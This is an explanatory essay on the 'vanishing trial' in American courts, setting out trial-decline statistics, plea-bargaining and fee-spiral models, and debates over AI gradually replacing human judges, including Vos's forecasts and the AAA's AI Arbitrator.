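# The vanishing trial as a precedent for AI replacing human judgment in the courts

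## How trials became rare while the right to trial stayed in force

American lawyers use "the vanishing trial" to mean a long decline in the share, and later the number, of cases that end in a trial. The right to a trial stayed in force throughout. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution still guarantees a jury trial to people accused of serious crimes, the Seventh still guarantees one to the parties in many federal lawsuits, and state constitutions have their own guarantees. Yet in the year to September 2025, about one in 240 federal civil cases reached trial, and about one in 50 federal criminal defendants stood trial.

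No legislature or court abolished the right to trial. Trials became rare as case after case ended in other ways. Artificial intelligence might displace human judges and officials in a similar way, with the right to a human decision remaining in law while machines make or shape most decisions. Whether the comparison holds depends first on what happened to trials, which court statistics record in fair detail.

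### How a case can end

In a jury trial, ordinary citizens hear the evidence and decide the facts, and a judge rules on the law. In a bench trial, the judge does both.

Many civil cases, which are disputes between parties rather than prosecutions, end in a settlement. The parties agree on terms, usually a payment, and drop the lawsuit. A judge can also end a civil case without a trial. The judge can dismiss it early on, for instance when the claim would fail even if everything the claimant alleged were true. Summary judgment usually comes later, after the two sides have exchanged evidence, when the judge finds no real dispute of fact and decides the case from the written filings. Some disputes go instead to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose ruling binds the parties. Often a contract they signed long before requires this.

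In criminal cases, the usual substitute for a trial is a plea bargain, in which the accused pleads guilty in return for a lighter charge or sentence. In doing so, the accused waives the right to trial, which means giving it up by choice. Because defendants can waive the right, it can remain fully in force even when almost no one uses it.

These endings differ in who decides. In a settlement, the parties decide the outcome instead of a judge or jury. In a plea bargain, neither judge nor jury decides guilt, though a judge still passes sentence. In a dismissal or summary judgment, the judge decides without a jury.

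### The civil courts

The standard measurements come from Marc Galanter, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin. Galanter (2004) found in *The Vanishing Trial* that trials resolved 11.5 percent of federal civil cases in 1962 and 1.8 percent in 2002. The absolute number of trials also fell by 60 percent from the mid-1980s, with declines in every category of case, so the share did not shrink just because courts were taking in more cases of the sort that never go to trial. In Senate Judiciary Committee testimony of the same title, Galanter (2005) gave a drop of only 20 percent between 1962 and 2002, while the number of cases closed each year rose fivefold. This drop is smaller because the number of trials rose until the mid-1980s, though more slowly than the number of cases, before falling.

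*A Grin without a Cat* (Galanter and Frozena, 2014) extended the series to 2012 and separated jury trials from bench trials. Jury trials fell from 5.49 percent of federal civil cases to 0.73 percent, and bench trials from 6.04 percent to 0.3 percent. Bench trials therefore fell further, although accounts of the decline usually focus on juries. Judges and juries now decide a smaller share of cases after hearing evidence in open court, but judges remain involved in other ways. Galanter found them more heavily involved in the early stages of cases than their predecessors, and Galanter and Frozena found that fewer cases now end without any action by the court.

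Even these low figures overstate how many trials were completed. The federal courts' administrative office counts any contested proceeding at which a party introduces evidence as a trial, even if the case settles partway through. Galanter and Frozena note that, in the years up to 2002, nearly a fifth of the cases that reached trial ended before the trial was complete.

The official series in U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* runs through the latest fiscal year with published figures. U.S. Courts changed its method partway through, so the figures for older years may differ from those it originally published.

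| Year | Federal civil cases closed | Trials | Bench | Jury | Share reaching trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 213,429 | 9,263 | 4,480 | 4,783 | 4.3% |
| 1995 | 229,325 | 7,443 | 3,317 | 4,126 | 3.2% |
| 2005 | 270,973 | 3,899 | 1,289 | 2,610 | 1.4% |
| 2015 | 274,362 | 2,968 | 877 | 2,091 | 1.1% |
| 2020 | 270,902 | 1,365 | 538 | 827 | 0.5% |
| 2025 | 407,379 | 1,681 | 499 | 1,182 | 0.4% |

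Over those 35 years, bench trials fell by 89 percent and jury trials by 75 percent. The 2020 row includes the first months of the pandemic, when many courthouses closed. The number of trials has recovered a little since then but remains far below its 2015 level.

A single court distorts the 0.4 percent trial rate for 2025. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by District and Action Taken* shows that the Northern District of Florida closed 149,259 of the year's cases and held 11 trials. Its open cases fell from 148,277 to 2,575 in twelve months, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Commenced, Terminated, and Pending*. The closed cases were almost certainly product-liability claims over earplugs. *MDL Cases Soar*, a note from the dispute-resolution organisation CPR, quotes a year-end report on the federal judiciary that ranks the earplug litigation there as the largest docket of its kind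 in history. Without Northern Florida, the national rate is about 0.65 percent. That is still well under the 2015 rate, so the long decline is real, but the apparent drop since 2020 is due to the Florida closures.

Trial rates also vary considerably by type of case. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken* shows that 6.2 percent of patent cases over generic drugs reached trial in 2025, compared with four of the 7,269 suits against the government over Social Security disability insurance.

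### The criminal courts and the states

According to Galanter's testimony, about 15 percent of federal criminal defendants stood trial in 1962 and under 5 percent did in 2002, while the number of trials fell by 30 percent. The share has since more than halved. U.S. Courts' *Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Type of Disposition and Offense* covers 82,042 defendants in the year to September 2025, of whom 75,151 pleaded guilty and 5,336 had their charges dismissed. Only 1,555, or 1.9 percent, were tried to a verdict, and 192 of those were acquitted.

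A more widely quoted figure comes from the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the agency that writes the federal sentencing guidelines. Its *Guilty Pleas and Trials in Each Circuit and District* reports that 97.7 percent of sentencings in the same fiscal year followed guilty pleas and 2.3 percent followed trials. According to the Commission's *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics*, its data cover 66,662 cases in which a court sentenced someone for a felony or a serious misdemeanor, so they leave out people who were acquitted or whose cases were dismissed. The 1.9 percent is therefore the better guide to a defendant's chance of having a trial.

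Trial rates also vary widely here, both by district and by type of crime. In the District of Columbia, 17.7 percent of the people sentenced had gone to trial, compared with 0.4 percent in the Western District of Texas. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* reports a trial share of 25.2 percent for murder and 0.3 percent for immigration offences. Immigration cases make up more than a third of the total, and without them the overall trial share rises to about 3.6 percent.

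In *Lafler v. Cooper* (2012), Justice Kennedy acknowledged for the Supreme Court majority that criminal justice today is "for the most part a system of pleas ..." Anthony Cooper had turned down an offer of 51 to 85 months on his lawyer's bad advice, gone to trial, and received 185 to 360 months. The state argued that a fair trial had cured any earlier mistake. The Court disagreed and held that the right to competent counsel covers plea bargaining. It treated bargaining as the stage where most defendants' cases are decided, and trial as a poor remedy for errors made there.

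Most American litigation takes place in state courts, where the records are patchier. Ostrom, Strickland and Hannaford-Agor (2004), in *Examining Trial Trends in State Courts*, assembled data from 1976 to 2002 for the National Center for State Courts. Their sample covers only the states with usable records, 23 for criminal cases and 22 for civil ones, which hold well over half the national population. Criminal jury trials fell from 3.4 to 1.3 percent of cases closed, and civil jury trials from 1.8 to 0.6 percent. In the 13 states that tracked felonies separately, jury and bench trials together fell from 9 to 3 percent of felony cases.

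In state courts, the number of trials fell less than their share of cases. Criminal jury trials dropped by 15 percent while the number of criminal cases closed more than doubled. State judges sitting alone also kept a much larger role than federal ones. Civil bench trials fell from 34 to 15 percent of cases, but there were still almost 470,000 in 2002. That number is somewhat uncertain because states define bench trials differently (South Dakota includes cases that end in a hearing) and state civil caseloads contain many family matters. Still, by 2002 trials had declined less in state courts than in federal courts, and the federal percentages for 2025 do not represent the country as a whole.

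### The precedent in five parts

In law a precedent is an earlier ruling that later courts follow. In the argument about AI the word has to mean something else, a causal model. It is easy to say that human judging may become rare just as trials did, but that is only a resemblance, and no prediction follows from it. A causal model says that a particular chain of causes produced the first outcome and would produce the second. Each link is then open to checking. For the trial, the chain has five:

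1. The formal right is unchanged. A formal right is one that the law still grants, whether or not people can afford to use it.
2. The pressure against using it comes from cost and delay. In criminal cases the cost includes the trial penalty, the extra punishment a person can expect after conviction at trial compared with pleading guilty to the same conduct.
3. Each person who gives up a trial makes a choice that is reasonable for that person.
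4. The sum of those choices removes the institution, although nobody chose that result.
5. The loss is hard to reverse.

The constitutional text clearly shows that the formal right to trial survives, but the evidence that cost and delay made trials rare is weaker. Galanter testified that rising cost and risk were among the stronger explanations, along with changes in procedure and in how judges see their job, but conceded that it is hard to say how much each contributed.

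A count of pleas and settlements cannot show whether the choices behind them were reasonable. Cooper would have received a far shorter sentence by taking the offer than he did after trial. Taking the plea would therefore have been sensible for him, but this leaves open whether anyone should have had to choose between those two sentences.

Federal juries still sat in 1,182 civil cases and reached verdicts on 1,324 criminal defendants in the latest year, so the claim that the institution disappears is too strong as stated. But trial is no longer an ordinary way for a case to end. This loss may also affect people who never wanted a trial, because parties settle partly by guessing what a court would decide, and Galanter suspected that formal rulings were coming to have less influence on those settlements.

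On whether the decline could be reversed, Galanter and Frozena concluded that it had become "institutionalized in the practices and expectations of judges, administrators, lawyers, and parties." Half a century of nearly unbroken decline is consistent with that conclusion, but it would be equally consistent with nobody having seriously tried to bring trials back.

Stating the precedent as a chain also shows where it would not apply. If a benefits agency replaced its officers with an algorithm and gave claimants no say, human decisions would disappear without any claimant choosing to give them up, and the history of the trial would be of little use in understanding the change. But every link could hold if people with a dispute could choose between a human judge in two years and a machine's ruling tomorrow.

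### Where AI could enter

"AI in the courts" covers at least three arrangements, and the precedent bears on them differently.

Case processing is the sorting, summarising, scheduling and drafting done around a decision. A program that condenses a 400-page file for a judge is one example. The judge still decides, but based on what the summary includes.

In a machine-assisted decision, a human uses AI output to reach or write the decision, then signs it. A judge might ask a language model for a draft ruling, change a few lines and issue it. The danger is hollowing out, in which a decision role keeps its legal status while the real decisions come to be made elsewhere. This would be hard to detect from court records. Researchers could chart the decline of trials because clerks record each trial, but clerks would record a bench trial the same way whether the judge adopted a machine's findings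 or reached findings unaided.

In a machine-made decision, an AI system or algorithm decides the outcome and no human judges the individual case. An example would be an online small-claims service that issued awards without anyone reading the file. This is the closest counterpart to the plea bargain, since the case would leave the human process entirely and a court that kept honest records could count how many cases did so.

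The human roles at stake also include those of jurors, arbitrators and benefits officials. Jurors decide facts and serve once, so they have no career or caseload to protect. Judges find facts in bench trials, rule on the law and pass sentence. Arbitrators do similar work in private, for parties who have agreed to accept the result. Benefits officials decide claims and hear the first appeals when an agency refuses one. For most claimants, that official is the last person who will hear them speak. The four trials among 7,269 disability suits reflect the law, under which a federal judge ordinarily reviews the agency's written record and takes no new evidence. If a machine took over the official's decision, claimants would keep the right to sue, but in nearly every case no human would have heard them in person at any stage.

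## The view that AI will displace judges as bargains displaced juries

On this view, AI could displace judges as bargains displaced juries even if no one abolished the human judge. It would be enough that a machine's ruling was cheaper and quicker, that litigants were free to choose it, and that each litigant who did so made it a little harder for the others to keep a human judge. The last condition matters most to the argument. If one person's choice left everyone else's options unchanged, courts could go on providing as many human hearings as people wanted, and a decline would only reflect people's preferences.

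So the argument holds only if one person's sensible choice can worsen the next person's position. This happens in plea bargaining, and two American law professors, Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar, worked out how.

### How five trials can produce a hundred guilty pleas

A prosecutor usually has the staff to try only a few of the people she charges. *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2010) argues that her threat of a trial still persuades so many of them to plead guilty because she deals with defendants one at a time and can choose whom to threaten.

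The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from their article. A prosecutor has charged 100 people and can hold five trials. Defendants who go to trial get eight years in prison on average, counting acquittals as zero, and the prosecutor offers each defendant six years for a guilty plea. If all 100 refuse, she tries five and drops the other 95 cases. As long as nobody knows who the five will be, each defendant has a 5 percent chance of being tried and so an expected sentence of 0.4 years, one-fifteenth of the six years offered.

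Then she announces the order in which she will bring people to trial. The five at the top now face a certain trial, so they plead guilty, since six years is better than eight. She still has all five trial slots, so the next five people move to the top and face the same choice. After twenty steps, all 100 have pleaded guilty. She has held no trials, and the defendants will serve a total of 600 years instead of 40. They could all plead guilty at once, because anyone on the list can work out what the people above will do.

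The published order matters a great deal. Suppose the prosecutor instead drew names at random from those who refused the offer. A defendant who expected the other 99 to refuse would refuse too. Even if only seven people refused, each would expect just 5.7 years, and the offer becomes the better choice only once the group shrinks to six. Resistance could therefore last under a lottery if defendants trusted each other to resist, though one who expected everyone else to plead would plead as well. A known order removes that possibility. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar add that the clearer a prosecutor's priorities are, the fewer trials she needs the capacity to hold. Often the order is clear without an announcement, since everyone knows that murder comes before theft.

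Defendants as a group would do better if they all refused to plead guilty, but most of them do not know one another, the prosecutor can start bargaining before she files charges, and no court would enforce a promise to hold out. Even a binding pledge would probably fail. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar imagine defence lawyers asking every client to sign a pledge not to plead guilty. The defendants whom the prosecutor would try first would decline, because for them signing means going to trial. The next group would then be first in line for trial and have the same reason to decline.

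*Plea Bargaining 201* (2009), a post on the criminal-law blog Simple Justice, objected that academic models of this kind leave out the defence lawyer, who ought to know how few cases the prosecutor can try and weigh offers accordingly. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar do discuss lawyers in the 2010 article. They note that a public defender's office could refuse all offers at once, and repeat a story from New York in which prosecutors began treating forgery as worse than robbery but dropped the policy when forgery defendants stopped pleading guilty to felonies. But a lawyer owes loyalty to each client separately, and for the client at the top of the list the offer is the better deal. They also doubt that a successful collective refusal could last, because the state funds the public defender and could give the work to scattered private lawyers.

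Supporters of plea bargaining often argue that it can only help defendants, since anyone who dislikes the offer can still go to trial. In the example, that argument fails for 95 defendants out of 100, who would not have been tried if the prosecutor had been unable to bargain. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar do not conclude from this that bargaining harms defendants as a group. A legislature that saw 95 cases in 100 collapse would probably give prosecutors more money or make trials cheaper, so 0.4 years is not a realistic figure for a world without bargains. They are right, though, that even if every defendant accepts an offer, the practice of making such offers may not leave defendants better off.

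It is less clear how much of this applies to AI. The plea model includes a prosecutor who wants pleas and chooses whom to target. A small business choosing between a human judge and a machine to settle an unpaid invoice faces no one like that. If its choice hurts other litigants, the most likely way is through shared costs.

### The same trap with a fee in place of a threat

When a service has large fixed costs and its users pay for it, each person who leaves raises the bill for those who remain. The next model applies this to courts. It is an illustration too, with invented figures, and it rests on these assumptions:

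- Keeping a human track open costs 9 million dollars a year, however many people use it.
- Its users pay the whole cost in equal fees, while the machine track is free.
- There are 10,000 litigants a year. The extra amount each would pay for a human judge over the machine lies somewhere between 0 and 4,000 dollars, and these amounts are evenly spread.
- A litigant stays on the human track as long as the fee is no higher than that amount.
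- In each round the court sets the fee by dividing its cost by the number of users in the round before.

If the fee is *p* and the most anyone would pay is *V*, the number of people who stay is 10,000 × (1 − *p*/*V*). The track breaks even when that number times the fee equals 9 million dollars. With *V* at 4,000 dollars, this happens at a fee of about 1,370 dollars, which about 6,580 people are willing to pay. The arrangement is stable, so if a few people leave for some temporary reason, the fee rises slightly and then drifts back.

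If the machines improve, *V*, the most anyone would pay for a human judge, might fall from 4,000 dollars to 3,500, with everyone else's figure falling in proportion. The track collects the most when it charges half of *V*, which brings in 10,000 × *V*/4. That maximum would fall from 10 million dollars to 8.75 million, and no fee would then cover the cost.

| Round | Fee | Litigants on the human track |
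|---|---|---|
| Before the machines improve | $1,368 | 6,581 |
| 1 | $1,368 | 6,093 |
| 5 | $1,677 | 5,209 |
| 10 | $1,950 | 4,429 |
| 13 | $2,327 | 3,352 |
| 14 | $2,685 | 2,330 |
| 15 | $3,863 | 0 |

The human track loses a third of its users over the first ten rounds and the other two-thirds over the next five. Around round seven it is losing about 3 percent of its users a round, which an administrator might well call manageable. Nobody has closed the track, and litigants left only because the fee was more than a human judge was worth to them. Yet all 10,000 litigants together would value having a human judge at 17.5 million dollars, nearly twice what the track costs.

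Whether the human track can survive depends less on how far *V* falls than on whether it stays at or above 3,600 dollars. At 3,600 dollars, 5,000 people pay 1,800 dollars each, which is just enough to keep the track going. Small improvements in the machines can therefore have little effect for years, until one pushes *V* below that threshold and the human track ends.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of fixed costs. If the court could cut judges as users left, keeping the cost at 900 dollars per case, about 7,430 people would stay permanently. An outside subsidy of 250,000 dollars a year, under 3 percent of the cost, would be just enough to keep the track open. Where the main drawback of choosing a human judge is the wait, departures instead shorten the queue and draw some people back.

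The spiral is therefore most plausible in private arbitration and in any court that a legislature expects to fund itself through fees. In a taxpayer-funded court, litigants who switch to AI do not raise the fees of those who stay with human judges. Their departure does make each remaining human decision look expensive to whoever sets the budget. The human track might still close, but only if that person decided to cut it.

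The harm is also distributed differently than in plea bargaining. If all 100 defendants had refused to plead guilty, 95 would have escaped punishment, at least until the legislature responded, and only the five at the top of the list would have done worse than by pleading. Closing the human track harms the litigants who cared most about having a human judge, because they can no longer buy one at any price. A litigant who would have paid only 200 dollars for a human judge loses nothing.

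### A judge's forecast from "basic economics"

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, expects litigants to behave much as the fee model assumes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) told the Judicial Institute for Scotland that "basic economics" makes it inevitable that machines will inform or direct routine judicial decisions. He expects courts to use the machines at first only where the parties agree, but he thinks acceptance will "rapidly become automatic" as people find that a machine can settle a routine legal question far faster and more cheaply.

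He had made the same prediction to law teachers two weeks earlier, in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* (2026), with a time frame of 15 to 20 years. His usual example is calculating personal injury damages, which he considers close to mechanical once a program can compare every recent award. He does not know how far routine decision-making will extend, but he guesses further than many people now imagine.

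In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a lecture at the Supreme Court of New South Wales in August, Vos (2026) said that once machine decisions prove as reliable as human ones, litigants may well prefer an answer in minutes at little or no cost to one from a judge after months or years. As evidence that people already accept such decisions, he pointed to eBay, which he said handles 60 million disputes a year and resolves 90 percent of them with no human involved. The figure shows that automated rulings can work at enormous scale, but it is weaker evidence about courts, because the disputes arise between buyers and sellers on a private platform, and an unhappy user can in principle still sue.

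Vos's forecast is an argument about incentives, and no court has yet tested it on the scale he has in mind. He said in August that most countries have neither built the specialised models nor tested them for reliability and bias. He also strongly favours new technology in the courts. He chairs the committee behind the Digital Justice System, an online service for legal advice and dispute resolution in England and Wales, and he thinks judges have no choice but to embrace AI. He expects change to be slow at first and then perhaps to accelerate. The fee model produces the same pattern, although Vos was not using that model and attributed the slow start to human caution.

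He does not expect human judges to disappear. In the April talk to law teachers, he said he could not envisage a time when they would lose the right to decide the hardest and most consequential cases. He also insists that nobody should give up a human judge without informed consent. If he is right on both points, human judging would survive in those cases while becoming rare in the rest. Trials have declined in a similar way, and are still fairly common in federal murder cases but almost unknown in immigration ones.

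Trials became rare without anyone amending the constitutional guarantees. Vos, by contrast, expects pressure to change the guarantees themselves, including the European rules that restrict automated decisions. He also says that courts in countries like Australia could not abandon human judges without new legislation. A legislature would then have to debate the question openly, which no legislature ever did for the jury trial as a whole.

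### Why people might stop wanting a human judge

In the fee model, the human track fails because better machines lead people to value a human judge less. That could also happen because people's values change. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, argue that AI in the courts will alter what lawyers and the public think justice is, and that this change will make AI easier to adopt.

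Re and Solow-Niederman contrast equitable justice with codified justice. Equitable justice relies on discretion, meaning a moral judgment about the particular person and facts. Codified justice values standard rules that officials apply to everyone in the same way. Most legal systems mix the two. Machines are good at consistency and at least appear impartial, so using them strengthens the case for codified justice. People who have come to value consistency will then find machines even more attractive. Re and Solow-Niederman expect the effect to be greatest where discretion now matters most, in criminal justice and in appeals.

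A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars discuss each other's work, explains why courts might shift from equitable justice toward codified justice. Equitable justice is expensive, codified justice promises to be cheap, and the firms that sell AI will have good reason to advertise the difference. The reviewer also stresses that the two authors do not regard the shift as inevitable. Codified justice existed before modern AI, in the federal sentencing guidelines and the grids that officials use to award disability benefits.

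The reviewer's own example is football, where referees can now consult video during a match. The video generally settles factual questions, such as whether the ball crossed the line, but it is only advisory when the referee is considering a penalty or a sending-off. Those decisions are matters of fairness as much as fact, and the worry is that having the video will gradually lead referees and spectators to treat fairness as one more thing to measure. The reviewer thinks it is too soon to say whether that would be bad for the game.

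If Re and Solow-Niederman are right, each year of machine decisions could slightly lower the amounts that litigants would pay for a human judge. In the fee model, a drop of just over 10 percent is fatal. Vos sees such a change in younger people, who he thinks have little patience with formality and do not recoil from the idea of a machine deciding a case, but he offered no survey in support. Repeated surveys of litigants who had used machine tribunals and litigants who had not would be needed to show whether using a machine changes what people want from a court.

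Experience with AI could also make people want human judges more. Re and Solow-Niederman themselves warn that AI may leave people feeling that the law is incomprehensible and has nothing to do with them. People who feel that way might prefer a human judge, and in a voluntary system with stable funding, they could go back to one.

### A judge with a thousand recommendations

So far it is litigants who have left the courts, but judges could also stop deciding cases while keeping their posts. In his August lecture, Vos described a system in which a program recommends an outcome and a judge has to approve it, and he gave China's approach to criminal sentencing as an existing example. He wondered how much time the judge would spend checking the program as confidence in it grew. He said the pressure of time and money will "inevitably" lead a judge who receives 1,000 decisions to approve what the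 machine recommends.

He did not say how long the judge would have. If it were four working weeks, or about 160 hours, each case would get a little under ten minutes, including time to read the file. That might be enough for a parking fine, but a judge deciding on a prison sentence could only confirm that the recommendation looked normal and could hardly form an independent view of the person.

When a judge approves a program's recommendations, the litigant waives nothing and may not know that anything has changed. The five-part chain from the history of the trial still roughly fits, but here the judge makes the reasonable choice. It is sensible for a judge with 999 other recommendations waiting to approve one more that seems plausible, but together those approvals produce a court in which the machine decides. Vos called the line between machine-assisted and machine-made decisions the hardest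 problem in the area, because a program can produce advice far faster than a judge can check it.

His "inevitably" is too strong for a prediction about how judges behave. A court could limit the number of recommendations per judge, or have judges decide a sample of cases before seeing the machine's answer. Both would reduce the savings that made the system attractive. Guidance in many countries already makes judges personally responsible for their decisions, but Vos thinks some will still be tempted to use AI in ways the guidance does not allow.

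### States that no longer need people to take part

The argument so far explains how human judging might dwindle, but not why anyone outside the courts should mind or why the loss would be hard to undo. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers an answer to both questions, though it discusses courts only briefly.

Kulveit and colleagues hypothesize that people could lose influence over the institutions they live under without any machine seizing power. Citizens now influence a state openly, by voting for example, but also without trying, because the state depends on their taxes and labour, and on officials and soldiers who are capable of refusing an order. The researchers think this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. Their historical evidence is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxes and so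 has less reason to listen to its people. If AI took over the work of government, any state could end up in that position.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss the legal system only briefly. People write, interpret and enforce the law, and they use discretion to soften rigid rules. The paper calls it "conceivable" that AI will come to draft legislation, interpret it and even make judicial decisions. Kulveit and colleagues see two dangers in that. Fewer people would take part in making and applying the law, and the law could grow so complex that ordinary people could no longer deal with it directly. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is or describe how a court would get there.

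Elsewhere they come close to describing hollowing out. In a milder version of their scenario, democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful," with politicians still voting on laws that AI systems have proposed, drafted and explained to them. A judge in the politician's position would be much like the judge with a thousand recommendations.

The jury would have suited Kulveit and colleagues' argument well, because a government that has to persuade a group of ordinary citizens before it can punish someone depends directly on those citizens. But the American jury trial dwindled during decades when the state still needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Its history shows that people can lose one form of participation while others continue, which supports the idea that such losses come piecemeal. It is not evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' more alarming claim that losses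 in the economy, culture and government will reinforce one another until nobody can reverse them.

### Who actually compares AI with the decline of juries

Most of these writers supply part of the argument without comparing AI to plea bargaining. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar were writing about prosecutors in 2010. Vos mentioned juries in his August lecture only as a legal obstacle, since Australia's constitution requires a jury for serious federal offences and he finds it hard to imagine that a machine could count as one. Kulveit and colleagues take their historical comparison from oil states. Re and Solow-Niederman come closer when they discuss how AI might supplant juries and deprive the public of experience in governing, but that is a different point from saying that AI will spread the way plea bargains did.

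Orna Rabinovich-Einy, a legal scholar who studies online dispute resolution, uses the phrase "vanishing third party", which echoes Galanter's "vanishing trial". The third party is the neutral person between the two sides of a dispute, whether a judge, an arbitrator or a mediator. When a case settled or ended in a plea, there was no trial, but a judge usually remained in the background. Software that resolves a dispute directly between the parties may leave no neutral person at all, a change that "vanishing trial" does not describe.

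*Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* uses the history of plea bargaining as a warning about automating the courts. It deals with the unintended consequences of replacing part of a legal system, which often come from people whom the change did not target. Its example is the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which Congress meant to limit judges' discretion and even out sentences. According to the article, the Act unexpectedly led most criminal defendants to plead guilty instead of going to trial. That overstates the Act's effect, since Galanter's figures show that trials were already the exception in federal criminal cases in 1962. The two models describe a spiral of individual choices, whereas here a legislature changed the rules for one purpose, and prosecutors and defendants adapted in ways it had not planned.

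## The view that machine decisions by choice would improve on what exists

Some people accept that human judges may decide a shrinking share of cases but deny that much would be lost. They argue that many cases already get very little human judgment, and that people should accept a decision for its quality and reasons, whoever or whatever made it. They also say that people can already choose such systems, so nobody needs to impose a machine judge on anyone.

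### What a machine would replace

Few people with a small civil case now get what they would most obviously lose to machine decisions, a judge who listens to both sides, weighs the evidence and explains the result. In *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020), the Pew Charitable Trusts found that, where records existed, more than 70 percent of debt collection suits over the previous decade had ended in a default judgment. In a default judgment, the creditor wins because the defendant never answered the claim, often without anyone testing the evidence. Fewer than one defendant in ten had a lawyer.

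*The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts* (2015), a study by the National Center for State Courts, covers more than 900,000 civil cases from ten large urban counties. At least one side had no lawyer in 76 percent of the cases, and three-quarters of the money judgments were for less than $5,200. In a case that small, a lawyer's bill can easily exceed the amount in dispute.

People who do appear in court may get very short hearings. *No Time for Justice* (2003), by the Lawyers' Committee for Better Housing, reported that cases observed in Chicago's eviction court lasted an average of one minute and 44 seconds. For *Three-Minute Justice* (2011), Smith and Maddan observed arraignments, the hearings at which defendants first answer the charge, for minor crimes in 21 Florida counties. These averaged just under three minutes, and nearly 70 percent of the defendants pleaded guilty or no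 contest during them. Both studies are old, come from groups that campaign for better legal representation, and don't give a national average.

Bridget McCormack has cited conditions like these in arguing for machine decisions. She was chief justice of Michigan before she became president of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of private arbitration. On the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, she wrote that AI could give people their day in court at a fraction of the present time and cost. She put the share of state civil cases with an unrepresented party at 75 percent, which fits the National Center's figure. She also wrote that 92 percent of Americans cannot afford a lawyer for their civil legal problems, which seems to mistake a share of low-income Americans' problems for a share of all Americans. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, reported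 in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans got too little help, or none, with 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems.

Giacalone (2026) also argues, in *Not a Robot Judge*, that many people never meaningfully reach justice at all, and that this is a much more immediate problem for them than being judged by a machine. He warns, however, that AI can reproduce bias, that its reasoning can be hidden, and that people can rely too much on answers that merely look authoritative.

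The figures on defaults and hearing times show that a machine would often replace a clerk's routine entry of default or a two-minute hearing, but not whether it would do better. A program that read every debt file could catch claims that were too old to enforce or that named the wrong person. But a defendant who ignored a paper summons might ignore an electronic one too, and a cheaper court would let debt collectors file more suits. Cursory hearings are also a reason to pay for better human ones, though people who favour machines doubt that any legislature will fund them.

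### Judging the decision instead of the judge

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, proposed a test for machine judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He named it after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten ordinary human judges would write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts would evaluate the opinions without knowing who wrote each one. Volokh thinks we should in principle accept the program as a judge if it does at least as well as the average human in the group and engineers can protect it from hacking.

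The program only has to match an average judge, since that is what most litigants get. It does not have to understand justice or be perfect. Volokh measures an opinion's quality by whether it persuades the people evaluating it. But a persuasive opinion can be wrong, especially if a program built to produce convincing text wrote it. Volokh can reply that we have no better way to assess human judges, whose reasoning is also hidden and whom we also know by what they write. That reply is stronger for questions of law than for questions of fact, because an evaluator reading a polished opinion cannot easily tell whether its author misjudged a witness or overlooked a document.

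Richard Susskind, a British writer on legal technology, reaches a similar conclusion in *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019), where he asks whether a court is a place or a service. If it is a service, people want a fair and final end to their dispute, and the courtroom is one way of delivering it. Susskind proposes a modest first step, in which human judges would decide suitable cases online from written submissions. Machines would decide some cases later. He points to backlogs of tens of millions of cases in India and Brazil to show how many people the present system fails.

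Thinking of a court as a service works well for someone owed 900 dollars, but less well where others have a stake in the process, as when a criminal court makes the state prove its case in public.

Litigants might also reject a machine's decision even if it were good. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested this in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). They gave members of the American public short descriptions of legal proceedings, including a consumer dispute, a bail decision and a criminal sentencing, and asked how fair the procedure was. The descriptions varied in whether a human or an AI decided, whether the person affected got a hearing, and whether people could interpret the decision.

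Participants thought the human proceedings were fairer than the AI ones. They also gave either kind of judge meaningfully higher fairness ratings for holding a hearing and for giving an interpretable decision. An AI judge that did both was rated about as fair as a human judge who did neither.

That supports the defenders' case, because a defaulting debtor gets something close to a human who offers neither. But it weakens their case wherever human courts hold proper hearings, because the human kept an advantage there. The participants were reading about other people's cases and had nothing at stake, so someone who has lost a home to a program's ruling may feel differently.

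More recent evidence about trust comes from an interested party, the American Arbitration Association. Its *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) announced a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it more than those who did not. Using AI may build trust, but people who already trust it are also more likely to use it. The finding also concerns professionals, not the people whose cases are at stake.

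### The AI Arbitrator

The AAA opened its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) gives an upper limit of 25,000 dollars for claims. That account and Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) describe the procedure:

1. Both parties agree to use the system. If the respondent refuses, the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration.
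2. Each side uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, in rounds of ten business days. The program summarises them, and the parties correct its summaries.
3. The program picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster and lists possible conflicts of interest. The parties can object to the choice.
4. The program writes a summary of the whole case, and both parties comment on it.
5. The arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, then settles the structure for the program's legal analysis.
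6. The program drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, makes any changes and issues it.

There is no oral hearing. The program learned from more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. McCormack described it in the American Arbitration Association's podcast *MAICON 2025 Highlights* as a set of up to 80 AI agents that handle different parts of a case.

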